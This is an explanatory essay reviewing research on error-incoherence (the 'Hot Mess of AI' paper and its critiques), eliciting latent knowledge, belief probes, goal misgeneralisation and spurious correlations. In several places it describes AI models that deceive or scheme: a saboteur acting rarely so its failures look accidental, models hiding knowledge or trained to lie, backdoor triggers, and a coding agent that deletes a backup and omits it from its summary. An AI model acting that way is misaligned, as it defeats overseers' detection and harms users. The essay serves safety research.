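Hägele and colleagues approach this by asking whether a model that gets something wrong does so in the same way each time. A watch that always runs ten minutes fast makes a consistent error, which statisticians call bias. A watch whose hands slip at random makes scattered errors, which they call variance. With a suitable way of scoring errors, the two add up to the total:

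$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead take one finished model and give it the same question many times. The answers can differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random. In some tests the researchers also changed the worked examples that came before the question. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. For a set of questions $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ it is

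$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means nearly all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

Take a question with four options, of which A is right. Write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0), and suppose that over many attempts a model answers A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the right answer:

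$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.48$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to their own average. An answer of A is 0.48 away from it on this measure, and each of the other answers is 0.88 away, so the variance is $0.4 \times 0.48 + 0.6 \times 0.88 = 0.72$. The total error is 1.2, and the error-incoherence is $0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6$. Other patterns of answers give other scores:

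| Answers over many attempts (A is right) | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% A, and 20% each for B, C and D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| 40% A, 60% B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.0 |

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, meaning consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance with accidents. But a model can make the same error every time for any reason. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them will always miss a cow on a beach, so it scores 0 for variance. A model that knows the camera watching a diamond is covered, but always reports that the diamond is safe, also scores 0. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model is confused or concealing what it knows.

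A high score can't distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones either. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer by accident on one attempt in ten, and another knowingly sabotages one attempt in ten, chosen at random. Both produce the pattern in the table's third row and score 0.9. Sohl-Dickstein, replying to a critic, said that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That holds for a schemer that acts on every attempt at a given task, but one that acts rarely and unpredictably would look like a model that makes careless mistakes.

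The score can also misrepresent a model's uncertainty. In some of the tests, the models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that answered "40% A, 20% B, 20% C, 20% D" every time would have no variance, so its uncertainty would count entirely as bias.

On a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the probability that the model passes. If the model fails with probability $q$, the squared bias is $q^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the error-incoherence is $1-q$. Over a set of equally weighted tests, it is the chance that the model would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again, which is useful to know whatever caused the failure.

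### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. These are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They were among the leading models when the researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, but much stronger models have since replaced them.

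The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, they tried to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers counted how many automated tests the resulting programs passed. The models also answered questions about themselves, such as whether they would accept being switched off, and the researchers compared each reply with the answer labelled safe. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

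In all of these settings, errors were more scattered when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked the same question about being disconnected many times, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it showed some of the highest variance in the set, so it isn't typical.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split a model's attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter half and a longer half, and did the same on SWE-bench using the number of actions. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered. Since both halves came from the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain the pattern.

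The comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. Suppose a short, plausible argument can lead only to A or B, while a long argument can lead to any of the four options. Any model's short attempts will then cluster on A and B, and its long ones will scatter. The experiment can't rule out that the questions cause this pattern. A critic on the forum LessWrong concluded from this that the experiments don't provide enough evidence to establish the paper's conclusion.

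Hägele and colleagues did not investigate why length and scatter are associated, but the association can still help to predict failures. They point out that variation tends to build up over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects it. If a model makes a mistake at step 3, every later step builds on that mistake.

One of two methods tested for reducing the scatter was to give models a larger reasoning budget through the settings their developers provide. This made errors slightly less scattered for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the difference in scatter between naturally short and long attempts.

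Averaging several attempts worked better. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the first row of the table, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and leave the squared bias at 0.48, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to about 0.27. But averaging doesn't help with actions that a model usually can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

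### Larger models

The results on model size are much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On the easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as models grew. On the hardest questions, they stayed about as scattered or became more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Results for two other model families were broadly similar, except that Llama 3's errors did not become more scattered on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

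Error-incoherence may rise on hard questions simply because models are learning. A model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 0.5. If a larger model chooses the right option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.8, even though its total error is 0.6 instead of 1.5 and it shows no new kind of failure. On easy questions, larger models may make far fewer occasional slips but still get a few questions wrong every time, which would lower the score.

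Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test in which the right goal was known exactly. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface shaped like a stretched bowl. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point overall, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. They conclude that the networks learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

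This is the paper's most direct test of whether models acquire aims or reliability first, but its setup is very different from the systems people worry about. Every training example pointed to the right goal, so a small network that missed the lowest point did so because it was not good enough at the task, not because it had learned a different goal. The variance also has a different meaning here, since the networks ran without randomness and the variation came from starting them at different points on the surface.

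### The forecast of industrial accidents

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their prediction doesn't settle whether such accidents would do less harm than deliberate misconduct.

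They also give a theoretical reason for the prediction. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. Nothing in this process by itself moves the text towards a fixed goal. Only an extremely small fraction of all systems that change step by step move steadily towards one, so a developer would have to work hard to get a model that does.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on LessWrong soon after the blog post, replies with an argument generated by another AI model. Systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction of all possible systems, yet language models write it very well because developers train them to. Companies are now training models to work on difficult problems over long periods, which requires the models to keep pursuing a goal.

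Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison with grammar and says his point was that every useful property takes work. On this view, the companies are working to reduce total error, but nobody is working on how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. As training continues, a model should get better both at pursuing goals and at pursuing the right one. Which improves first is an open question that the theoretical argument doesn't settle.

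The critique mainly objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherence". The paper defines it as the share of error that comes from variance, but its conclusions about future AI shift to the ordinary meaning, in which an incoherent agent can't hold on to a purpose. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it hardly ever fails and could carry out a long plan without difficulty.

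Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model like this would still be much better to have, because any goal it pursued against its training would change from one attempt to the next and over time. This is partly right, since a system that chose a new goal every day would keep undoing its own work. A competent system with one fixed wrong goal would usually fail in the same direction, so scattered failures are some evidence against a system of that kind. But they are weak evidence about a system that behaves well whenever anyone is measuring it, because its hidden aim would not show up in the test errors, and the errors it did make could be ordinary mistakes.

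The two sides also disagree about how to read the results on model size. According to the critique, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, one of the additional families, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions, for example. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two are the 2023 survey and the test with the stretched bowl. The third, the only one that measures how the errors of real language models change with size, gave mixed results.

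The researchers conceded part of the criticism. One of them wrote that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post, which the team had put together in a hurry, and revised it. The revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and describes the results as one piece of evidence about future failures.

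*The Hot Mess of AI* has also changed. Its abstract in the programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The current version says that their failures become more incoherent, and it calls the measure "error-incoherence". It keeps the forecast of industrial accidents.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the paper leaves out another kind of failure. A model might give steady, plausible answers that drift further from reality with each update, while passing every routine check. Kinne, who has founded a company to detect such drift, argues that the split into bias and variance can't reveal it. Kinne is right about tasks that have no list of correct answers, which include much of the work people want from AI. Where there is such a list, a model that drifts away from it will show growing bias.

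### What remains of the forecast

Other researchers have found that models remain unreliable as they improve. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as databases and web services. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they report that accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. *Key Findings*, Princeton's summary of the project, reports moderate reliability gains on highly structured tasks and barely any on open-ended ones.

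Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent's results are repeatable, whether it copes with a reworded request or a failing tool, and whether its confidence predicts its success. For repeatability, they run each task several times, find the success rate $p$ and calculate $(2p-1)^2$. Two agents that each succeed on half of their attempts can score differently. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0.

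Like error-incoherence, this score can get worse as a model improves. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task scores 0.64, and if its success rate rises to 50%, its score falls to 0. We should therefore expect some inconsistency from an agent that has partly mastered a task. If people keep moving agents on to such tasks, as the argument from harder work predicts, the inconsistency will persist.

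Variation also does not always lead to failure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs they gave them. Agents that chose and ordered their tools more consistently succeeded more often, but variation in the inputs was not significantly related to success. An agent can therefore vary its inputs from run to run and still reliably pursue the same goal.

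Together, these studies make a good case that capable models will keep making scattered mistakes, particularly on long tasks, and that increasing model size alone will not eliminate them. They give much less support to the idea that a model's failures become aimless as it gets more intelligent. They also don't show whether a model knew better when it failed, because they measure its outputs and actions, not what it represents internally.

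Hägele and colleagues' prediction also has an important exception. They divide bias into the model's consistent departure from the goal its training rewarded and the difference between that goal and what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where success meant giving the right answer or passing a test. But where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the second part would come to dominate the error as capable models reduce the rest.

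The human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues fails consistently in this way. A person could therefore accept every measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI* and still expect unreported knowledge to be the main danger on questions whose answers nobody can check. Hägele and colleagues themselves conclude that research on badly chosen training goals has become relatively more important.

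## The case that the two kinds of failure cannot be cleanly separated

Some researchers doubt an assumption behind both forecasts, that in every failure the model either knew better or didn't. It may be unclear what the network believed, or one part may have tracked the truth while another produced the answer. A spurious correlation can also lead a well-informed, skilful model to pursue the wrong goal, so that it seems both confused and competent.

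### A representation is not yet a belief

If researchers could read everything that the vault's predictor represents about the diamond, they might find several conflicting answers. To forecast what a thief will do, the predictor may track where the thief thinks the diamond is. It may do the same for the guard, the owner and any other AI with access to the sensors. Only one of these representations is the predictor's own view, and it might have no label that identifies it.

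Even a reporter that has learned to read the predictor instead of simulating a human could be wrong about what the predictor believes. If the predictor also models a very well-informed observer who nearly always agrees with it, the training cases won't show whether the reporter is reading the predictor's beliefs or the observer's. If it is reading the observer's, it will give the wrong answer when the two disagree. A belief may also have no representation of its own. The predictor might have no marker for "the room is empty", so the reporter would have to infer this from the absence of any recorded person.

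*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses a story about stock tips to show why finding information in a network doesn't show that the network believes it. A forecaster has an uncle whose tips are always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite and is always right. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they aren't what he believes, and he keeps buying shares according to his own opinion. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to turn activations into correct answers, regardless of how the network uses them.

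They therefore borrow three conditions from work by Harding on language processing. A pattern of activations represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern could be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, go on to propose four conditions for a representation in a language model to count as belief-like:

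- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** it gives the same verdict on sentences that mean the same, and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when working out what to write.

To illustrate the last condition, they imagine someone asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

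No single condition is enough. Take coherence, and let $C(x)$ mean that most people believe the statement $x$. Then

$$\Pr(x \wedge C(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg C(x)) = 1$$

The first term is the probability that $x$ is both true and commonly believed, and the second is the probability that it isn't. They add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation do, so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" rather than just "true" could pass this check. It would probably pass an accuracy test too, because researchers can only test a probe on statements whose truth is settled, and people commonly believe most of those. The tool researchers would use to tell knowledge from confusion can therefore have the same problem as the cow classifier. Levinstein and Herrmann found a simple case of this problem, in which probes that did well on plain statements did badly on their negations.

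A representation can satisfy each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree. The pattern that separates true from false statements about cities seems to change when the statements contain "not", which is weak evidence against uniformity. If a model tracks the truth with different mechanisms for different subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. The best answer to whether such a model knew the truth may then be "to some extent".

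Levinstein and Herrmann reject some sceptics' argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They say it confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether language models also track the truth is an empirical question.

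Even with a settled definition, a model's beliefs may change with its instructions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they gave Gemini a character to play in a scenario from the MASK benchmark, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. The claim to be Qwen was also less persistent when they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, though a researcher who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would have recorded it as a lie.

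Christiano and colleagues reply that they don't need a theory of belief, because they can choose examples, such as the covered camera, on which any reasonable theory would agree. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), likewise limits the aim to "straightforward" questions that have an unambiguous answer known to the model. Christiano and colleagues also defend their use of tidy Bayes nets. They accept that real predictors will be messier, but argue that a training method should at least work on the simple ones, and they see no reason to think that mess would make honesty easier to achieve.

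This is a good reason to start with the clear cases, and we can reject a method that fails on them without settling what belief is. But it doesn't show that most real failures will be clear. A company whose model has just misbehaved has to deal with that case, even if it is unclear. The impossibility theorem has a similar limit, because Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of the world. We can conclude little from their results about a network whose information is too scattered to form such a model.

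### When a model's answer and its activations disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, perhaps because he sang in a band called The Police. A probe trained on the same model's activations favours "no". One possible reading is that the model knew the right answer and gave the wrong one.

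Liu and colleagues point out that both the answer and the probe's reading are matters of probability, and that they can disagree in at least three ways. The figures here are invented to show the pattern:

| Kind of disagreement | Probability the model's answer gives to the truth | Probability the probe gives to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 5% | 52% |
| "Deception" | 5% | 95% |
| Heterogeneity, on some questions | 95% | 50% |
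| Heterogeneity, on other questions | 50% | 95% |

In confabulation, the model's answer is confidently wrong, but the probe gives no confident reading that contradicts it. The probe may still score better, since a reading near even odds will sometimes fall on the right side. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others, so neither is a reliable guide to what the model "really" thinks. Only the pattern labelled "deception" looks like unreported knowledge, and Liu and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks because they don't claim the model intended anything.

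They tested two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Confident contradictions between the answer and the probe were rare on general yes-or-no questions and on science questions. They were more common on a set of crowdsourced factual claims, but the probe also made many errors there. In four of the six combinations of model and question set, a weighted average of the answer and the probe was more accurate than the probe alone. On science questions, for example, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%. The answer and the probe therefore each contained some information that the other lacked.

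Part of the probe's advantage came from training on many labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any. After GPT2-XL was also trained on the correct question-and-answer pairs, its own answers were more accurate than those of the original model's probe on two of the three sets. A model that hadn't learned how to do the task could therefore have looked as if it was withholding knowledge.

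The experiment used models that are now very old and only one wording of the prompt for each set, so the proportions may be quite different in current models. The categories are still useful because they show that a correct probe and an incorrect answer can come from a model that was merely unsure, or from one with two ways of answering that don't share all their information.

### A model that partly knows

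A network might also represent a statement as true while processing one word and as false a few words later. Or one circuit might drive an action while another represents that action as wrong.

Suppose a user asks a coding model to free some disk space, and the model deletes the only backup of the user's work. Inside the model, one circuit makes it more likely to delete large, old files, while another represents that the user would want to keep this one. Asking whether "the model" knew the user would want the backup treats the two circuits as one thing.

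Whether the model knew depends on what else the second circuit does. A researcher could test this by disabling the circuit and running the task again. If the model behaves exactly as before, the information was present but had no effect, like the outline of a cow that a classifier computes but never uses. If the model originally left the deletion out of its summary but mentions it once the circuit is disabled, the information was shaping its behavior, and it would be reasonable to say that the model knew. This test applies the 2021 report's requirement that a feature play a causal part on the specific input in question, and it fits Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

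In an awkward intermediate case, the circuit does nothing during the deletion but produces the right answer when someone asks the same model whether it is safe to delete a sole backup. Similarly, a person who has just moved house might absent-mindedly drive to the old address. They know where they live, and would say so if asked, but they didn't use that knowledge while driving. Requiring such a model to note what each file is for before deleting anything might be enough to prevent the mistake. The same requirement would not help a model that had no idea what the file was, and a model that was concealing something could write a misleading note.

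The question still has meaning for a divided model, but it becomes more specific, because one has to ask which part carried the information and what that part controlled. Researchers can also deliberately build clear cases of a model knowing the truth and not reporting it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that they contradicted in their answers. Cooney checked the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and found that they carried over to new tasks. But detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Even when the distinction is real in a particular model, it can be very hard to apply from outside.

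### The coin at the end of the level

A spurious correlation left the cow classifier misinformed, but such a correlation can instead affect what a system pursues, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The software generated many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

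The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the raw score is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference could simply be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

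As far as training goes, this is the same mistake as the classifier's. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every level, just as cows and grass appeared together in the photographs. The same remedy also works. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

The agent's actions, however, are competent, and it can finish levels it has never seen before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares competent and incompetent failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong route, the agent followed the guide skilfully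 past every obstacle and kept losing points. Its input included those losses, so it had the information it needed to stop.

CoinRun is weaker evidence that the agent had an accurate picture of the world, because nothing in the experiment shows that the agent noticed the coin and passed it by. The agent clearly tracks walls and enemies, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. They also found that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how promising a situation is, gave about the same estimates with or without a visible coin.

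Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, provides a clearer example. Shah and colleagues gave it ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, in each of which the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknown letters. When they then gave it $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied "6", correctly answered 8. Gopher can hardly have needed to be told the value of 6. Its instructions said to give the answer once it had all the values, but it still asked a question because every sample dialogue had included them. The misleading pattern changed its behaviour without impairing its arithmetic.

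CoinRun also provides a real example of a divided system. The critic gave its highest scores to positions beside the end wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor, the part that chooses the moves, had learned to keep going right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. It left the place the critic scored highest, so there is no single answer to what "the agent" was trying to reach.

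This argument does show that we can't tell which kind a failure is from how it arose. A human simulator arises because training never separated what is true from what people would conclude, but the system it belongs to still contains the truth. So not every spurious correlation a model has learned is a failure through confusion.

The reply is that whether the training data distinguished two rules is a separate question from whether anything in the finished network tracks the truth when the answer is wrong. The difference still affects what developers can do. In CoinRun they can move the coin and reward the agent correctly, but in the vault they can't correctly label a perfect fake picture. Langosco and colleagues add that ability and goal are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where understanding how the game works is different from understanding what earns points. In a system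 that only labels pictures, it is less clear what having the right abilities and the wrong goal would mean.

### What the distinction can still predict

One way to make the distinction useful without deciding what a belief really is would be to ask which description better predicts behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this for goals. They compared the probability of a system's path through a small maze under two hypotheses, one that it was an agent heading for some goal, and the other that it was a device following fixed rules. On their definition, a system that earns little reward has misgeneralised its goal if

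$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the path, and $p_{\text{agt}}$ and $p_{\text{dev}}$ are its probabilities under the agent and device hypotheses. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it came from an agent. For a system that got stuck when the starting point moved, the figure was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, but it shows how a difference of kind can be measured by degrees.

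Smith and colleagues similarly hold that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog has only learned that whining opens the door, it will probably keep whining after its owner has clearly stopped believing it, whereas a dog that takes account of the owner's beliefs should try something else.

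The two kinds of failure are harder to separate when developers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever it sees a certain trigger. The model might know that these answers are false, or training might have led it to treat the trigger as changing the right answer. These two explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose that, after the trigger, the model says Lyon is the capital of France, and the user then asks it to book a train to the capital. A booking to Paris would suggest that the model was still acting on the truth, while a booking to Lyon would fit either a changed belief or a falsehood kept up consistently.

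The same approach works for the camera and the diamond. If nothing in the model tracks the photograph in front of the lens, telling it about the photograph should change its answer. If it has learned to report what the person watching would conclude, telling only the model should not change its answer, but the answer should change once that person finds out. If it is concealing the theft to bring about some result, its answer should depend on whether reporting the theft would interfere with that result.

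Real models may fit none of these descriptions exactly. A model that correctly predicts the footage from four out of five covered cameras has partial knowledge of tampering, and its answers might improve with either more training on covered cameras or a better way of asking. Smith and colleagues also warn that a model's behaviour may be consistent with several descriptions. An observer can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions, because it is fairly safe to assume that the animal wants food or safety. But both the beliefs and the goals of a language model are uncertain, and in conversation its words may be the only evidence of either. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions, such as coding agents, because an action can contradict what the model has said.

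## Does greater capability remove reliance on spurious correlations?

Larger models trained on more varied data should stop relying on spurious correlations that sometimes fail in the training data, but may keep relying on ones that never fail there. How much this matters depends on how many important correlations never fail in training, and how often they fail once people use the model.

### Why scale should help

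Suppose 70% of the doctors in a language model's training text are men. A model that gives "he" a probability of 70% whenever a sentence about a doctor needs a pronoun will have an average loss of about 0.88 bits on the pronoun (guessing a coin toss gives a loss of 1 bit). But in most texts, it is already clear which doctor is meant. A model that keeps track of this might be 99% sure of the pronoun and right 99% of the time, which would cut the loss to about 0.08 bits. A small network may need its limited capacity for more common words, but a larger one has room to keep track of the doctor, and training pushes it to do so because relying on the 70% figure can't lower the loss any further.

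More varied data helps by supplying exceptions to false patterns. If one document in 10,000 breaks a pattern, a million documents contain 100 exceptions and a billion contain 100,000. A model that relies on the false pattern has to learn each exception separately, while a single rule based on the true cause covers every case. This is why some people expect larger models to drop false patterns.

Models that do better on data like their training data generally also do better on unfamiliar data, a trend researchers call "accuracy on the line." But this is weak evidence that models have stopped using false patterns, according to research by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). They found that many popular image benchmarks show accuracy on the line because the false patterns in the training data do no harm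 in the test data, so a model can rely on them and still do well.

Their contrasting example is a collection of lung X-rays. The images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A classifier that detects tubes will score well on similar images but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A more capable tube detector would score higher but be no better at finding those patients.

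### When two patterns never come apart

If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the ordinary prose is in English, a classifier can separate code from prose by language alone. Sorting by language and sorting by type of text both fit every example, so more data like this can't show which rule the developer meant. In 2026, researchers tested which rule a language model learns in such cases.

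They chose 37 features of a text, such as its language, whether it contains code and whether it states falsehoods. For each workable pair, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on texts in which the two features always went together, then tested it on texts in which they did not. For instance, after training on Spanish code and English prose, the model classified Spanish prose and English code by language. Counting both ways of matching up each pair of features, there were 1,326 such tests.

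The researchers could predict most of the results by giving each feature a single number, its strength. Let $d_{AB}$ be how strongly the trained model favours feature A over feature B on the test texts, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Then

$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two strengths. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language had a strength of 6 and code a strength of 3.8, the difference would be 2.2, and the model would favour the label suggested by the language at odds of about 9 to 1. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its result from all the others, they picked the right winner 92.4% of the time.

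Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were among the weakest features. In one contest, the model learned to separate emotional lies from unemotional truths. It then classed an unemotional passage with the truths, although every sentence in the passage was false. A developer who built a lie detector from such data could easily end up detecting emotional language instead.

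Scale helped somewhat. In a model with 27 billion weights, about sixteen times as many as the smaller model, all the safety-related features became stronger under ordinary training. The improvement was large for harmfulness and smaller for the other features, most of which stayed near the bottom.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt during training helped more, though it barely affected probes. In the larger model, it worked quite well even for lying, which suggests that the model could already recognise lies but had learned to rely on something else. In such a case, greater capability leaves the spurious correlation in place but changes the failure from confusion to something closer to unreported knowledge.

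The researchers also added exceptions, labelled according to the weaker feature. The number of exceptions mattered, not their share of the data. This favours larger datasets, because ten times as much data with the same proportion of exceptions contains ten times as many exceptions. But exceptions don't always carry over to new cases. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, the model correctly handled the other in only 69% of pairs, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.

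The results come mainly from one small model, and AI systems carried out most of the experiments. According to the write-up, the overall picture has about an 80% chance of being right, and at least one conclusion is probably wrong.

### Causes that the data does not record

A model can also be confused about what causes what. Suppose it learns from health records that show who carries a cigarette lighter but not who smokes. Carrying a lighter will predict lung cancer, although it doesn't cause it. Write $C$ for cancer, $L$ for carrying a lighter and $S$ for smoking. Then

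$$\Pr(C \mid L) = \Pr(C \mid L, S)\Pr(S \mid L) + \Pr(C \mid L, \neg S)\Pr(\neg S \mid L)$$

Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get the disease. In a town where 80% of the people with lighters smoke, 8.2% of the people with lighters will get it. In a town full of campers, where only 20% of the people with lighters smoke, 2.8% will. A model trained on equal numbers of people with lighters from both towns will learn a risk of 5.5%, which is wrong in both. More records won't help unless they contain some clue to who smokes or which town each person lives in.

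The confusion matters more when the model has to act. If its job is to prevent cancer, it may recommend confiscating lighters.

By 2022, some researchers had used this to argue against relying on scale. Developers train language models largely on fixed collections of text and then let them act in the world, where their actions create situations the text never covered. A model trained only on observations may have learned patterns that no longer hold once it acts. The researchers thought this problem might not stop models from becoming highly competent, but was more likely to stop them from reasoning with human concepts.

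Researchers had already found this problem in much smaller systems. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that networks trained to predict what an expert would do can perform worse when given more information. For example, suppose a network learns to drive from video that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network may learn to rely on it instead of the road. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never gets the signal it learned to brake on. The paper's remedy was to let the network act, or to question the expert, to find out which factors really matter.

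Newer imitation methods can have the same weakness. In the simulated tasks of *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a hidden factor changed between training and use. Every method that ignored causes fell to nearly 0% success, while methods that adjusted for them kept much more of their performance. However, one method failed completely in the humanoid maze tasks with or without the adjustment.

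The main reply to the 2022 argument is that language models learn from more than raw correlations. Their training text also includes explanations of causes, such as that smoking causes cancer, and the warning that correlation is not causation. Most people learned these things by reading too. A model might also infer who smokes from other entries in the records. Developers can then train it further by letting it act and rewarding good results, so a model that confiscates lighters can learn that doing so doesn't change cancer rates.

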